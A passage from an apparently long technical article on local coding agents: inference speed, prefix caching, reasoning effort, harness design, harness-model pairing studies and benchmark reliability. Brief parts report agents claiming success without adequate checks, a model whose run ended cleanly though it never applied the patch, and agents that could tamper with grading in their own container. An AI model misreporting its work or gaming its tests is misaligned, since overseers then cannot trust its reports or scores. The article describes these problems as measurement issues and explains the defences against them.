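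Mixture-of-experts models usually gain less from speculative decoding. The drafted tokens in a pass may each need different experts, so the server reads more weights to check them. In Qwen3-Next, for example, a pass over five tokens could require up to fifty routed experts instead of ten.

### Prefix caching

A drafter speeds up only the output, and agents process far more input than output. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3.8-27B on the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, the model took in 9.87 billion tokens and produced 128 million, a ratio of 77 to 1. Some of those evaluations involve long documents, but much of an agent's input is the earlier conversation, which the harness resends after every tool call.

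Prefix caching avoids reprocessing the part of a prompt that repeats the previous one. The server keeps the KV cache after each request. When the next request arrives, the server compares its tokens with the stored ones, starting at the first token. It reuses the cached keys and values up to the first difference and runs prefill only on the rest.

An agent might start with 30,000 tokens of instructions, as Cline can, and make 40 requests, with the conversation growing by 1,000 tokens between requests. Without prefix caching, the server processes almost 2 million input tokens, which would take an RTX 5090 at least eight and a half minutes at the ideal rate. With prefix caching, it processes at most 69,000 tokens, which would take about 18 seconds at the same rate. Prefix caching also lowers prices on Alibaba's hosted service, which discounts cached input by 80%, according to Artificial Analysis'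 page on Qwen3.8-27B.

The match has to start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. A harness that puts the current time near the top of its instructions makes the server recompute nearly the whole conversation on every turn. Shortening the conversation to save memory or deleting old reasoning also makes the server reprocess everything after the first change. Qwen3.8 has a setting that keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, which should keep more of the prefix intact. Unsloth recommends considering this setting for accuracy, even though it uses more tokens.

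Reusing a cache after part of the prompt changes is harder in models with linear attention. The server can cut off an ordinary cache at any token, but it can't remove the latest tokens from the fixed-size tables in Qwen3.8-27B's linear-attention layers. Instead, it has to save copies of the tables at intervals and resume from the last copy before the change.

When several agents share an accelerator, one agent's conversation can push another's out of memory, so the second agent must start its next turn with a full prefill.

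### From tokens per second to minutes per task

With prefix caching, the model spends most of its time on a long task decoding, so the number of tokens it writes matters as much as its speed. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task as output tokens divided by output speed, including the wait for the first token. Multiplying its published times by its published speeds gives the approximate number of tokens per task. The figures for Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen4-35B-A3B come from its comparison of small open-weight models, *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*.

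| Model | Hosted speed | Minutes per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (extra-high effort) | 64 tokens/s | 28.8 | about 111,000 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 164 tokens/s | 15.4 | about 152,000 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (extra-high effort) | 222 tokens/s | 15.4 | about 205,000 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B generates tokens three and a half times as fast as Qwen3.8-27B but finishes a task less than twice as fast, because it writes nearly twice as much. It also generates tokens a third faster than Inkling 2 Mini but finishes a task no faster, because its output is longer.

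These speeds come from data centres, and the average task mixes coding with office work and science questions, but the token counts still allow a rough estimate for local machines. At the DGX Spark's limit of 15 tokens per second, Qwen3.8-27B would need about two hours for the average task. Qwen4-35B-A3B would need about 85 minutes at Raschka's 40 tokens per second. It runs more than two and a half times as fast but would save less than a third of the time, because it generates more tokens. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8-27B at 75 tokens per second would take about 25 minutes, slightly less than the hosted service, and a threefold gain from speculative decoding would cut that to about eight minutes. These estimates leave out prefill and the time needed to run the project's own tests.

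### How much reasoning to allow

Much of this output is reasoning that the user may never read. Qwen3.8-27B has three levels of reasoning effort, low, medium and extra high, and users can also turn reasoning off. Extra high is the default. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' page on Qwen3.8-27B listed these results for the hosted model:

| Reasoning effort | Minutes per task | Output tokens, whole index | Wait for first token of an answer | Index score |
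|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 27.9 | 128 million | 84 s | 20 |
| Medium | 23.1 | 89.3 million | 18 s | 18 |
| Low | 19.3 | 77.3 million | 14 s | 16 |
| Off | 15.0 | 37.5 million | 4.5 s | 10 |

Medium effort looks like a reasonable compromise for interactive work. It lowers the score by a tenth and cuts the wait for an answer by almost four fifths. Turning reasoning off saves nearly half the time per task but halves the score.

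Willison found the default reasoning setting poorly suited to a small job. He asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG code, and it took 21 minutes, using 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the answer. With reasoning off, the same prompt took 137 seconds. That drawing was clearly worse, with a misshapen bicycle frame, but Willison did not think the better one was worth the wait and recommends starting with low effort or none. At first, the model also kept running out of context before it finished reasoning, because his software's default limit was 8,192 tokens.

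Unlike a drawing, an agent's job takes many requests. Alibaba warns that lower reasoning effort can make a job take longer. An agent that thinks less may edit the wrong file, run the tests, read a long error message and start again, and each extra turn adds tokens. In Artificial Analysis' averages, however, the time per task falls at every step down in effort. Some jobs could still get longer while the average falls, and a quick failure also counts as a short task. For a repair that has to succeed, the time until the tests pass, including failed attempts, is a more useful measure.

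Pinggy suggests lower effort for interactive edits and higher effort for unattended runs, which fits both the averages and Alibaba's warning. Another approach is to train the model to stop sooner. AICrier describes a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B that hit a 94,000-token limit on 3 of 100 coding problems, compared with 13 for the original, and solved 90 instead of 83. At 46 tokens per second, each answer that hits the limit wastes 34 minutes. With only 100 problems, the difference in score could be due to chance, but the drop in answers that hit the limit is less likely to be.

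The choice of harness can matter as much as the effort setting. Claude Code seemed to use about twice as many tokens as Codex in Raschka's trials with local models.

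## How the harness turns model output into actions

In the date-import example, the harness repeated a loop of prompt, tool call, execution and result. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven, including Codex, OpenCode and Cline, use this loop as their main structure.

Local users often combine a model, an inference server and a harness from three different developers. Each may work well on its own, but a mismatch between them can make a capable model look weak.

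### The chat template

Developers train a model on conversations in a fixed layout, where special tokens mark the start and end of instructions, messages, tool descriptions and tool results. The chat template, which usually comes with the weights, converts the harness's request into that layout. Most templates produce text that the server splits into tokens. Kimi K3 instead uses a program that builds the token sequence directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

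A faulty template is easy to miss because the model may still write fluent text. In one experiment in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the template packaged with Qwen2.5-7B showed the example tool call in doubled braces. The model copied the braces, and the inference server recognized no calls in 1,734 replies. llama.cpp's parser recovered the calls.

Sometimes the tool descriptions never reach the model. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama checks a flag in each model's template before accepting a request with tools. It rejected such requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 without running the models. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports a less visible fault in DeepSeek-Coder's template, which never inserts the tool descriptions, so the model receives no information about which tools exist.

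Official templates can be wrong too. The same paper reports that the template recommended for Mistral models in vLLM raised the error rate from 2% to 42%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises Kimi K2 users to use copies of the model with templates updated after a particular correction. Someone who downloaded a model in its first week may still have a bug that its developer has since fixed.

### The tool-call parser

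A parser separates the model's reply into reasoning, the answer and any tool calls. Models write their calls in different formats, so the parser has to match the model. vLLM's documentation lists one parser for the whole Qwen2.5 family, but in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* that parser recognized no calls from Qwen2.5-Coder at any model size. A community-written parser with a matching template succeeded on 196 of 200 test requests.

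A parser written for one model may not work on another with a similar name. *IntentKV* (2026) reports that SGLang's parser for GLM-4.5 produced garbage from the output of GLM-4-9B-Chat, an earlier model that uses a different format.

These faults can change a benchmark score more than the choice of model does. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues like those in SWE-bench Lite. OpenAI had reported 62%. The researchers traced the gap to the harness's parsing of tool calls, and the score rose to 64.6% after they fixed it. Each failure had also wasted more than one turn, because the harness returned an error marking the call as malformed and the model then used later turns to repair a call that had been correct.

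A server can prevent malformed tool calls by blocking every token that would break the format. This method, called constrained decoding, removed parsing failures in Tang and Zheng's tests, but it sometimes left the model unable to finish its reply.

A reply may contain no parsed tool call because the model has finished, because it wrote a malformed call, or because it never tried to call a tool. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a developer's account of using local models for coding, 144 replies from Gemma 4 ended normally without a parsed call. Some of these may have been final answers, but the saved replies also included eight different malformed calls. In *IntentKV*, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo answered the research questions from memory and never called a tool. The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to read the raw, unparsed reply.

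### Running commands and editing files

Harnesses differ in what they preserve between commands. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, starts a new shell for each command, so if the model changes directory or activates a Python environment, the change is lost before the next command. OpenHands keeps its working environment, so the same sequence of commands can succeed there and fail in mini-SWE-agent.

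A common edit tool takes the old text and the new text. To repair the date import from the earlier example, the model might ask the harness to replace `"%m/%d/%Y"` with `"%d/%m/%Y"`. The harness searches the file for the old text and rejects the edit if it finds no exact match, so one wrong space makes it fail. Rombaut found this kind of tool in five of the 13 agents and attributes its spread to models making more mistakes with line numbers and standard patch formats. Aider has 13 edit formats and chooses one according to the model.

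File paths can also cause errors in tool calls. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, some test folders had Korean characters in their names, and Qwen Code required the models to copy those names into absolute paths. Qwen3-32B's tool calls broke off at the first Korean character in 15 of 36 runs, and Qwen3-8B misspelled the path in 10 of 18 runs in one of the two settings.

### Truncation and compaction

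A failing test suite can print thousands of lines, so many harnesses limit how much command output they keep. SWE-agent can keep only the first output and the most recent ones. AutoCodeRover shows at most three full results for each search. If the omitted text contained the error message, the model may run the same command again, which looks like aimless repetition in the log.

When the conversation approaches the context limit, the harness has to compact it. Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode have a model summarize earlier turns. Gemini CLI then has the model check whether the summary lost anything important. Cline lets the model decide when to summarize. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction and crashes when the context overflows.

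Some of these defaults suit hosted models better than local ones. OpenCode first removes old command output but keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of it. With Microsoft's 64,000-token limit for Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card, that output alone could fill over 60% of the window. The harness also needs the context limit set on the server. If it uses the model's advertised window instead, compaction starts too late and the server rejects the request.

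Compaction also takes longer on a local machine, because the model has to write the summary and the shortened conversation no longer matches the cached prefix. SWE-agent has a setting that moves its cut-off point only once every few steps, so the server can reuse its cache in between.

### The stopping rule

Most harnesses stop when the model replies without a tool call or runs a command to submit its work. If a harness fails to parse a tool call, it can treat the reply as a final answer and end the run early. mini-SWE-agent instead treats a badly formatted reply as an error, adds a message about the format to the conversation, and lets the model continue.

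The opposite problem is a model that never finishes. It may repeat the same search, or make an edit and then undo it. A simple limit on turns, tokens or time eventually ends the run, but it does so whether the agent is stuck or making slow progress.

### Six harnesses and three models on the same tasks

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested how much the combination of harness and model matters by running three models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1,800 runs in total. vLLM served the models on one H100 NVL, the 94 GB version of NVIDIA's H100, with a suitable tool-call parser for each model.

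Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion, also with about 3 billion active. It was the only one of the three models to run with reasoning turned on. Devstral Small is a dense model with 24 billion parameters.

In OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, the model chooses each action. AutoCodeRover has separate phases for searching the code and writing a patch. Agentless follows a fixed sequence in which the model never runs commands. The researchers left out some of the testing steps in AutoCodeRover and Agentless, and had Agentless write only one candidate patch per task, so the results may underestimate the full versions.

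Each cell below gives the number of tasks resolved out of 100, followed in brackets by millions of tokens per resolved task.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 61 (26.3) | 51 (6.9) | 44 (6.9) |
| OpenHands | 63 (15.6) | 42 (5.1) | 54 (4.3) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 (9.5) | 49 (6.2) | 22 (9.9) |
| SWE-agent | 22 (87.8) | 51 (11.0) | 31 (6.7) |
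| AutoCodeRover | 19 (4.8) | 28 (1.2) | 27 (1.1) |
| Agentless | 39 (0.1) | 23 (0.2) | 17 (0.2) |

Qwen3-Coder-Next's resolution rate varied by 44 points across all the harnesses, and by 41 points across the four that remain when the two simplified ones are excluded. GLM-4.7-Flash's rate varied by only nine points across those four. SWE-agent tied for the best result when running GLM-4.7-Flash but had one of the worst when running Qwen3-Coder-Next, so a ranking of harnesses made with one model is weak evidence of how they would rank with another.

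Each combination attempted each task only once. With 100 tasks, chance alone could move a rate near 50% by about ten points either way, so the table can't show whether OpenHands or OpenCode is better for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The six harnesses together solved 79 of the tasks with that model, 16 more than the best single harness. But that total took six attempts per task, and six attempts with OpenHands alone might have solved as many.

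The SWE-agent result conflicts with Alibaba's own figures. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives 70.6% with SWE-agent, 71.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% with OpenHands on the same benchmark. Different limits may explain much of the conflict. Alibaba allowed 300 turns, and by the end of one stage of training the model was using about 130 turns per task. Zhao and colleagues capped each run at 262,144 output tokens and also tightened some harnesses' own limits when runs took too long. Loops or exhausted budgets ended 95% of their failed SWE-agent runs. Part of the 44-point range may therefore come from the settings rather than harness design, and a user who sees a similar pattern should try raising the limits before changing the model.

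### How the runs failed

The study sorted all 1,100 failed runs into five types:

| Type of failure | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without progress, or exhausted budget | 193 | 107 | 86 | 35.1% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 93 | 128 | 141 | 32.9% |
| Claimed success without adequate checks | 18 | 41 | 82 | 12.8% |
| Changed none of the right files | 19 | 33 | 77 | 11.7% |
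| Breakdown between model, harness and environment | 16 | 47 | 19 | 7.5% |

Breakdowns like those described in the previous sections account for only 7.5%, probably because the researchers had already chosen the right parsers. Someone setting up a model for the first time should expect more of them.

The harness strongly affected the type of failure. Loops and exhausted budgets made up 50% of Devstral Small's failures in mini-SWE-agent but only 7% in OpenHands. Qwen3-Coder-Next seems to need a harness that notices repetition, while Devstral Small would gain more from help finding the right file and checking the repair. The researchers suggest these changes but did not test them.

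These shares are approximate. Two Claude models labelled the runs and agreed on 71% of them, and one of them then settled the disagreements. If a run fitted several types, it was given whichever came first in a fixed order.

### Tokens per solved task

The token figures are the total input and output tokens across all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next used 87.8 million tokens per solved task, more than nine times as many as with mini-SWE-agent. With prefix caching, however, the wait isn't necessarily nine times as long.

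The researchers compared these results with published runs of two hosted models from 2025 in OpenHands on the same 100 tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 68 tasks at about 2.8 million tokens each, and GPT-5 solved 70 at about 1.0 million. Thirteen of the 18 local combinations used more tokens per solved task than either hosted model. The other five all used Agentless or AutoCodeRover, and each solved at most 39 tasks.

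Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands came within seven tasks of GPT-5 but used roughly 15 times as many tokens per task. The runs used different settings, and the token counts for the hosted models are estimates from public transcripts, at four characters per token. The estimation method can't easily explain such a large difference in token use.

### Command-line tools and MCP

Harnesses also differ in how they give the model access to outside services. Some use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to list its tools and describe each one and its arguments. Others give the model a shell and rely on its training to use command-line programs such as `git`.

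MCP can use a lot of tokens because many harnesses send the full list of tool descriptions with every request. GitHub's official MCP server publishes 44 tools, so with such a harness, an agent that needs 20 requests sends all 44 descriptions 20 times.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on one small job. The agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a patch the researchers supplied, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. One of the five models, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on the researchers' own hardware. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's input tokens in each harness.

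| Harness | Command line only | With GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 17,416 | no MCP support |
| Pi | 25,548 | no MCP support |
| OpenCode | 66,448 (incomplete) | 111,826 |
| Codex | 83,247 | 2,418,828 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 66,320 |
| Claude Code | 94,572 (incomplete) | 188,183 |
| Qwen Code | 306,490 | 397,922 |

The largest run used 139 times as many tokens as the smallest, which used 17,416 in Tau. The largest was in Codex with MCP, where the model repeated itself across 108 tool calls before it finished. A similar model on an RTX 5090 would ideally read about 4,000 input tokens per second. At that rate, without prefix caching, it would take ten minutes to read the largest run's tokens and about four seconds to read the smallest's.

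The table shows one run per configuration. When the researchers repeated runs with their local models, the highest token count among a configuration's completed runs was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and 5.4 times in the worst case. The Codex run is an outlier, but the run with the next-highest count still used 23 times as many tokens as Tau.

In 13 direct comparisons across all the models, runs with MCP used from less than half as many tokens to 29 times as many as runs without it. The median was close to equal, so the study does not show that MCP itself is wasteful. How the harness delivers the tool list may matter more. Hermes sends only seven tool descriptions per request and looks up the others on demand. In completed MCP runs, it used about a third as many tokens as the harnesses that sent the whole list, though it differs from them in other ways too.

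The smaller harnesses are appealing for local use, but the job was short and the researchers had already written the patch, so the results are weak evidence of whether Tau or Pi would help a model find a difficult bug. The results also give no reason to trust an agent's own report, since in one repeat run Tau exited without an error although the model had never applied the patch.

### Training for a particular harness

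In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether a model can learn a particular harness. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four harnesses by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They then tested each copy on all of SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training |
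|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Training on just 293 tasks raised the model's score in Codex by 22.6 points. The model evidently had much of the coding ability it needed but hadn't learned to use Codex's tools or submit work the way Codex requires. Before training, the model scored highest in Alibaba's Qwen Code, and training barely improved that score.

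The Qwen3-Coder-Next report describes how this dependence arises. Alibaba trained the model on examples of agents working in six harnesses, including SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code and Qwen Code. Adding examples from one harness steadily improved results in that harness but helped much less in others. Skills learned in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, though transfer in the other direction was somewhat better. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that a model can come to rely on how its training harness orders the conversation, and does worse when another harness orders it differently.

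A model learns the format of a tool call in training. In the common JSON format, every line break and quotation mark inside code needs an extra symbol, and these symbols are easy to get wrong in a long edit. Alibaba added an XML-style format that avoids this problem, trained its model on many other formats too, and penalized invalid calls. Training on more formats raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified when the amount of data was held constant.

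Alibaba also tested whether models could follow the tool-call formats of five coding tools. Its own model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, wrote 83% to 98% of its calls correctly, depending on the tool. GLM-4.7, a much larger model, wrote 100% correctly in one tool and 0% in another. Alibaba's test may favour its own model, but GLM-4.7 is capable enough that its 0% score was almost certainly due to the format.

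Some models, however, do better in another harness than in their developer's own. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 25.8% in Qwen Code and 34% to 36% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Qwen3.5-4B had nearly the same starting score in Pi as in Qwen Code, perhaps because Pi's few simple tools resemble what most models have already seen. In Raschka's test of only five tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better in Codex than in Qwen Code.

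Researchers disagree on how far training in varied harnesses can solve the problem. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models in 18 versions of a harness with different instructions, tools, feedback, context handling and workflow. They then tested the models in Claude Code, which they had not used in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 32.0% on three benchmarks of general agent work before training, 35.4% after training in one fixed harness and 41.2% after training in the varied ones.

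Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose by less than one point in those harnesses, with no clear gain in a fifth harness not used in training. The model was weak to begin with, and the training data covered only 183 tasks, so a stronger model with more data might gain more. The choice of harness had a much larger effect. Averaged over all its versions, the model resolved 2.1% of tasks in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands.

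## How local coding agents are evaluated

A score such as 63 out of 100 on SWE-bench Verified depends on the tasks, the limits on the agent and how strict the grader is. Benchmark developers change all three between versions, often without renaming the benchmark.

### From an issue to a score

A repository benchmark tests an agent on problems that programmers have already fixed. The benchmark's developers take an issue, such as a bug report, from a real project and find the commit that fixed it. They restore the project to its state just before that commit and put it in a container, an isolated environment with the programs the project needs. The agent gets the text of the issue and works in the container as in the date-import example, but it never sees the original fix or the tests that came with it.

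When the agent stops or reaches a limit, the grader runs those hidden tests on the agent's version of the code. Some of the tests failed before the original fix. The rest already passed, and they check that the agent's changes haven't broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass. For the date import, the hidden tests might check 25 April as well as 3 April, so an agent that had only added an exception for 3 April would fail.

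An agent with full control of its container could also tamper with the grading. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench developers have graded in a separate container and copied only the agent's finished files into it. This prevents many kinds of cheating and lets the developers regrade saved work if they later correct a test.

Benchmarks for coding agents often need correcting. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one task, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query but the tests expected Spark SQL. Eight tasks allowed so little time, memory or processing power that even the reference solutions could not finish consistently. Correcting the defects hardly changed the agents' ranking but raised their scores by up to 12 points, so a flawed benchmark can understate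 what agents can do even if it ranks them correctly.

### Five benchmarks and their versions

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Version, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix one issue in an open-source Python project | a fixed set of 500 tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes, often across several files | V2, 642 tasks |
| DeepSWE | Complete longer pieces of repository work | v1.1 |
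| Terminal-Bench | Finish a job through the command line | 4.1, 66 tasks |
| FrontierCode | Change a project well enough for its maintainers to accept the result | 2.0, 132 tasks |

Most model cards still report scores on the first, 731-task version of SWE-bench Pro, so Pinggy leaves the benchmark out of its main comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls SWE-bench Pro problematic and DeepSWE a close approximation of it. However, the two benchmarks can rank small models differently. In Nanbeige's figures, Qwen3.8-27B scores slightly higher than Nanbeige4.3-33B on SWE-bench Pro (61.7% to 60.3%) but much lower on DeepSWE (42.5% to 65.5%).

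Terminal-Bench goes well beyond code repair. Its tasks include system administration, model training and security work, and an agent may have to submit a database snapshot, a formal proof or a music score. When the first number of the benchmark's version changes, everyone has to rerun their agents, but when the second changes, they only have to regrade saved runs. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and allowed eight hours for each task. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

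FrontierCode requires more than passing tests. The company Cognition built its tasks with maintainers of open-source projects. According to Artificial Analysis, the grader combines hidden tests with criteria that a language model applies. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, as does a run in which the agent looked up the solution. Other changes get a weighted score, so a result of 15% doesn't mean the agent completed 15% of the tasks.

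### Why one model scores both 73% and 6%

Qwen3.8-27B has results on all five benchmarks, from several testers:

| Benchmark and version | Score | Tester | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | Thinking Machines Lab | shell commands only |
| SWE-bench Pro v1 | 61.7% | Alibaba | not given |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2% | Thinking Machines Lab | mini-SWE-agent |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0% | Alibaba | Terminus |
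| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.3% | Nanbeige | same for all models |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6% | Artificial Analysis | mini-SWE-agent |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 14.9% | Artificial Analysis | Stirrup |

The 73.0% comes from Qwen's model card. Pinggy reports the other scores, including the 5.6%, which it attributes to Artificial Analysis. That figure is consistent with the firm's published method, which runs each of the 66 tasks three times, because 11 successes in 198 attempts is 5.6%. Nanbeige competes with Alibaba, but its result on version 4.0 is nearly the same. The low score is therefore probably real, and the 67-point drop needs an explanation.

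Harder tasks can explain most of the drop. The Terminal-Bench developers compared hosted models on versions 2.1 and 3.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 75.7% to 14.3%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 74.6% to 14.6%. Both started close to Qwen3.8-27B's score and lost about 60 points, apparently with the same harness. Version 2.1 had become too easy to separate the best models. By October 2026 the leading model had reached 87.64%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

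Changes to the graders probably had little effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model, scored 67.2% on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, and 68.2% on version 4.1, although Pinggy describes the tests in version 4.1 as stricter. Corrections to the tasks mostly help agents by making unfair tasks solvable, and the longer time limit also helps. Removing two tasks that every current model could solve would lower a model's score, but by three points at most.

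The effect of the harness is harder to isolate. When Artificial Analysis moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0, it also replaced Terminus 2 with mini-SWE-agent, so the difference between its scores before and after reflects both changes. On version 4.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 68.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 59.7% in Claude Code on the public leaderboard. A badly matched harness can lower a model's score by far more than that, as it did for Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent. Running Qwen3.8-27B on both versions in a single harness would show how much the harness matters here.

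Context length may also have affected the scores. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so every step of a run, up to 500 in Artificial Analysis' tests, has to fit in the context window. Qwen3.8-27B had a window of 256,000 tokens, while Nanbeige4.3-33B has twice as many and scored 29.3%. But a long window isn't enough by itself, since Beam 1.0 and MiniMax-M3, two far larger models with million-token windows, scored 3.0% and 2.0%. The share of Qwen3.8-27B's runs that ended because the context was full would show how many tasks it could have failed because of its shorter window.

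The last possible cause is training on the test. The tasks in version 2.1 are public, and a model trained on them or close imitations could score higher than its general ability warrants. Benchmark developers try to prevent this with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let AI companies find the tasks and filter them out of training data, but this works only if the companies do the filtering. The drop from 73% to 5.6% is weak evidence either way, because the newer tasks are also public and the hosted models fell almost as far.

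Both scores may be accurate for the tasks they measure. A developer who mostly wants help with ordinary bugs would learn more from SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE than from either version of Terminal-Bench. The 5.6% score is important for someone who plans to leave an agent unattended for hours.

### What happened when the tests became private

Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has also fallen, although its weights have not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists a score of 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this equalled GPT-5.6 Luna's score, and called the model "truly astonishing". The model's score was 34 on version 4.3.2 and is 20 on version 5.0.2. Because scores change between versions, Raschka (2026) records the version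 and date with every score in *AA Intelligence Index*.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index's change to version 5 on 28 October 2026 attracted the most attention. Tests with private tasks or hidden answers rose from 45% of the index in version 4.3 to 60%. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading hosted one grew from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model in that comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. GLM-5.3 scored 32, down from 44 when version 4.3 came out.

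IT之家 concluded that training on public questions had inflated scores, and that private tests removed this effect. Some results fit that explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on the private FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 25.5%, against 46.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Open-weight models do not always trail hosted models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. IT之家 found the gap most striking on two benchmarks whose tasks anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level academic questions, where the best hosted model scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34%, and the best hosted model scored 63%. On the private FrontierCode, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of the hosted Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna.

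Version 5 also changed the subjects, the difficulty and the weight given to long agent tasks, and any of these changes could widen the gap even if no model had seen a test question. The lower scores therefore show that the older index overstated how close open-weight models were on the kinds of work in the new one, but not that anyone trained on the old tests. Showing that would require comparing results on public tasks with results on new private tasks of the same type and difficulty.

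The overall index is a poor guide to coding because coding makes up only a quarter of it. Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B both score 20 overall, but their averages on the two coding tests, using the index's own weights, are about 11 and 18 respectively. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which puts models released since November 2022 on one scale. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8-27B has 303 points on that scale and Nanbeige4.3-33B has 306.

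### Reliability over several attempts

Most benchmarks report the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. A user may care more about whether at least one of several attempts works, or whether all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chances over k attempts are:

- at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success every time = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 22% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure matters to a developer who can recognize a good repair and discard the others. Without a reliable check, extra attempts only produce more code to read. The second matters for a job that runs unattended every night, where even an agent with a 90% success rate has only a 59% chance of getting through five nights without a failure.

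These formulas apply to repeated attempts at one task, but a benchmark average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks with 90% probability each and the rest with 30% probability each. Its average is 60%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds on 83% of tasks, and all three succeed on 38%. If it always solved the same 60% of tasks and never the others, both figures would be 60%, and retrying would not help. Distinguishing these cases requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

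### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, so its result has a sampling error. For n tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true success rate. The table assumes p is 60%. The last column shows how far apart two equally good agents could easily score if each ran on its own set of tasks.

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% of results fall within | Difference between two equal agents |
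|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.1 points | 48–72% | up to 17 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50–70% | up to 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 56–64% | up to 6 points |

Repeating each task three times reduces the error less than tripling the number of tasks would, because a task that is too hard for the agent is usually too hard every time. Artificial Analysis' 198 attempts at Terminal-Bench therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of 198 tasks would. Even if they counted as only 66 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B's true rate would probably lie between about 2% and 14%. That range is far below 73%, but it is too wide for the difference between 5.6% and 6.3% to be meaningful.

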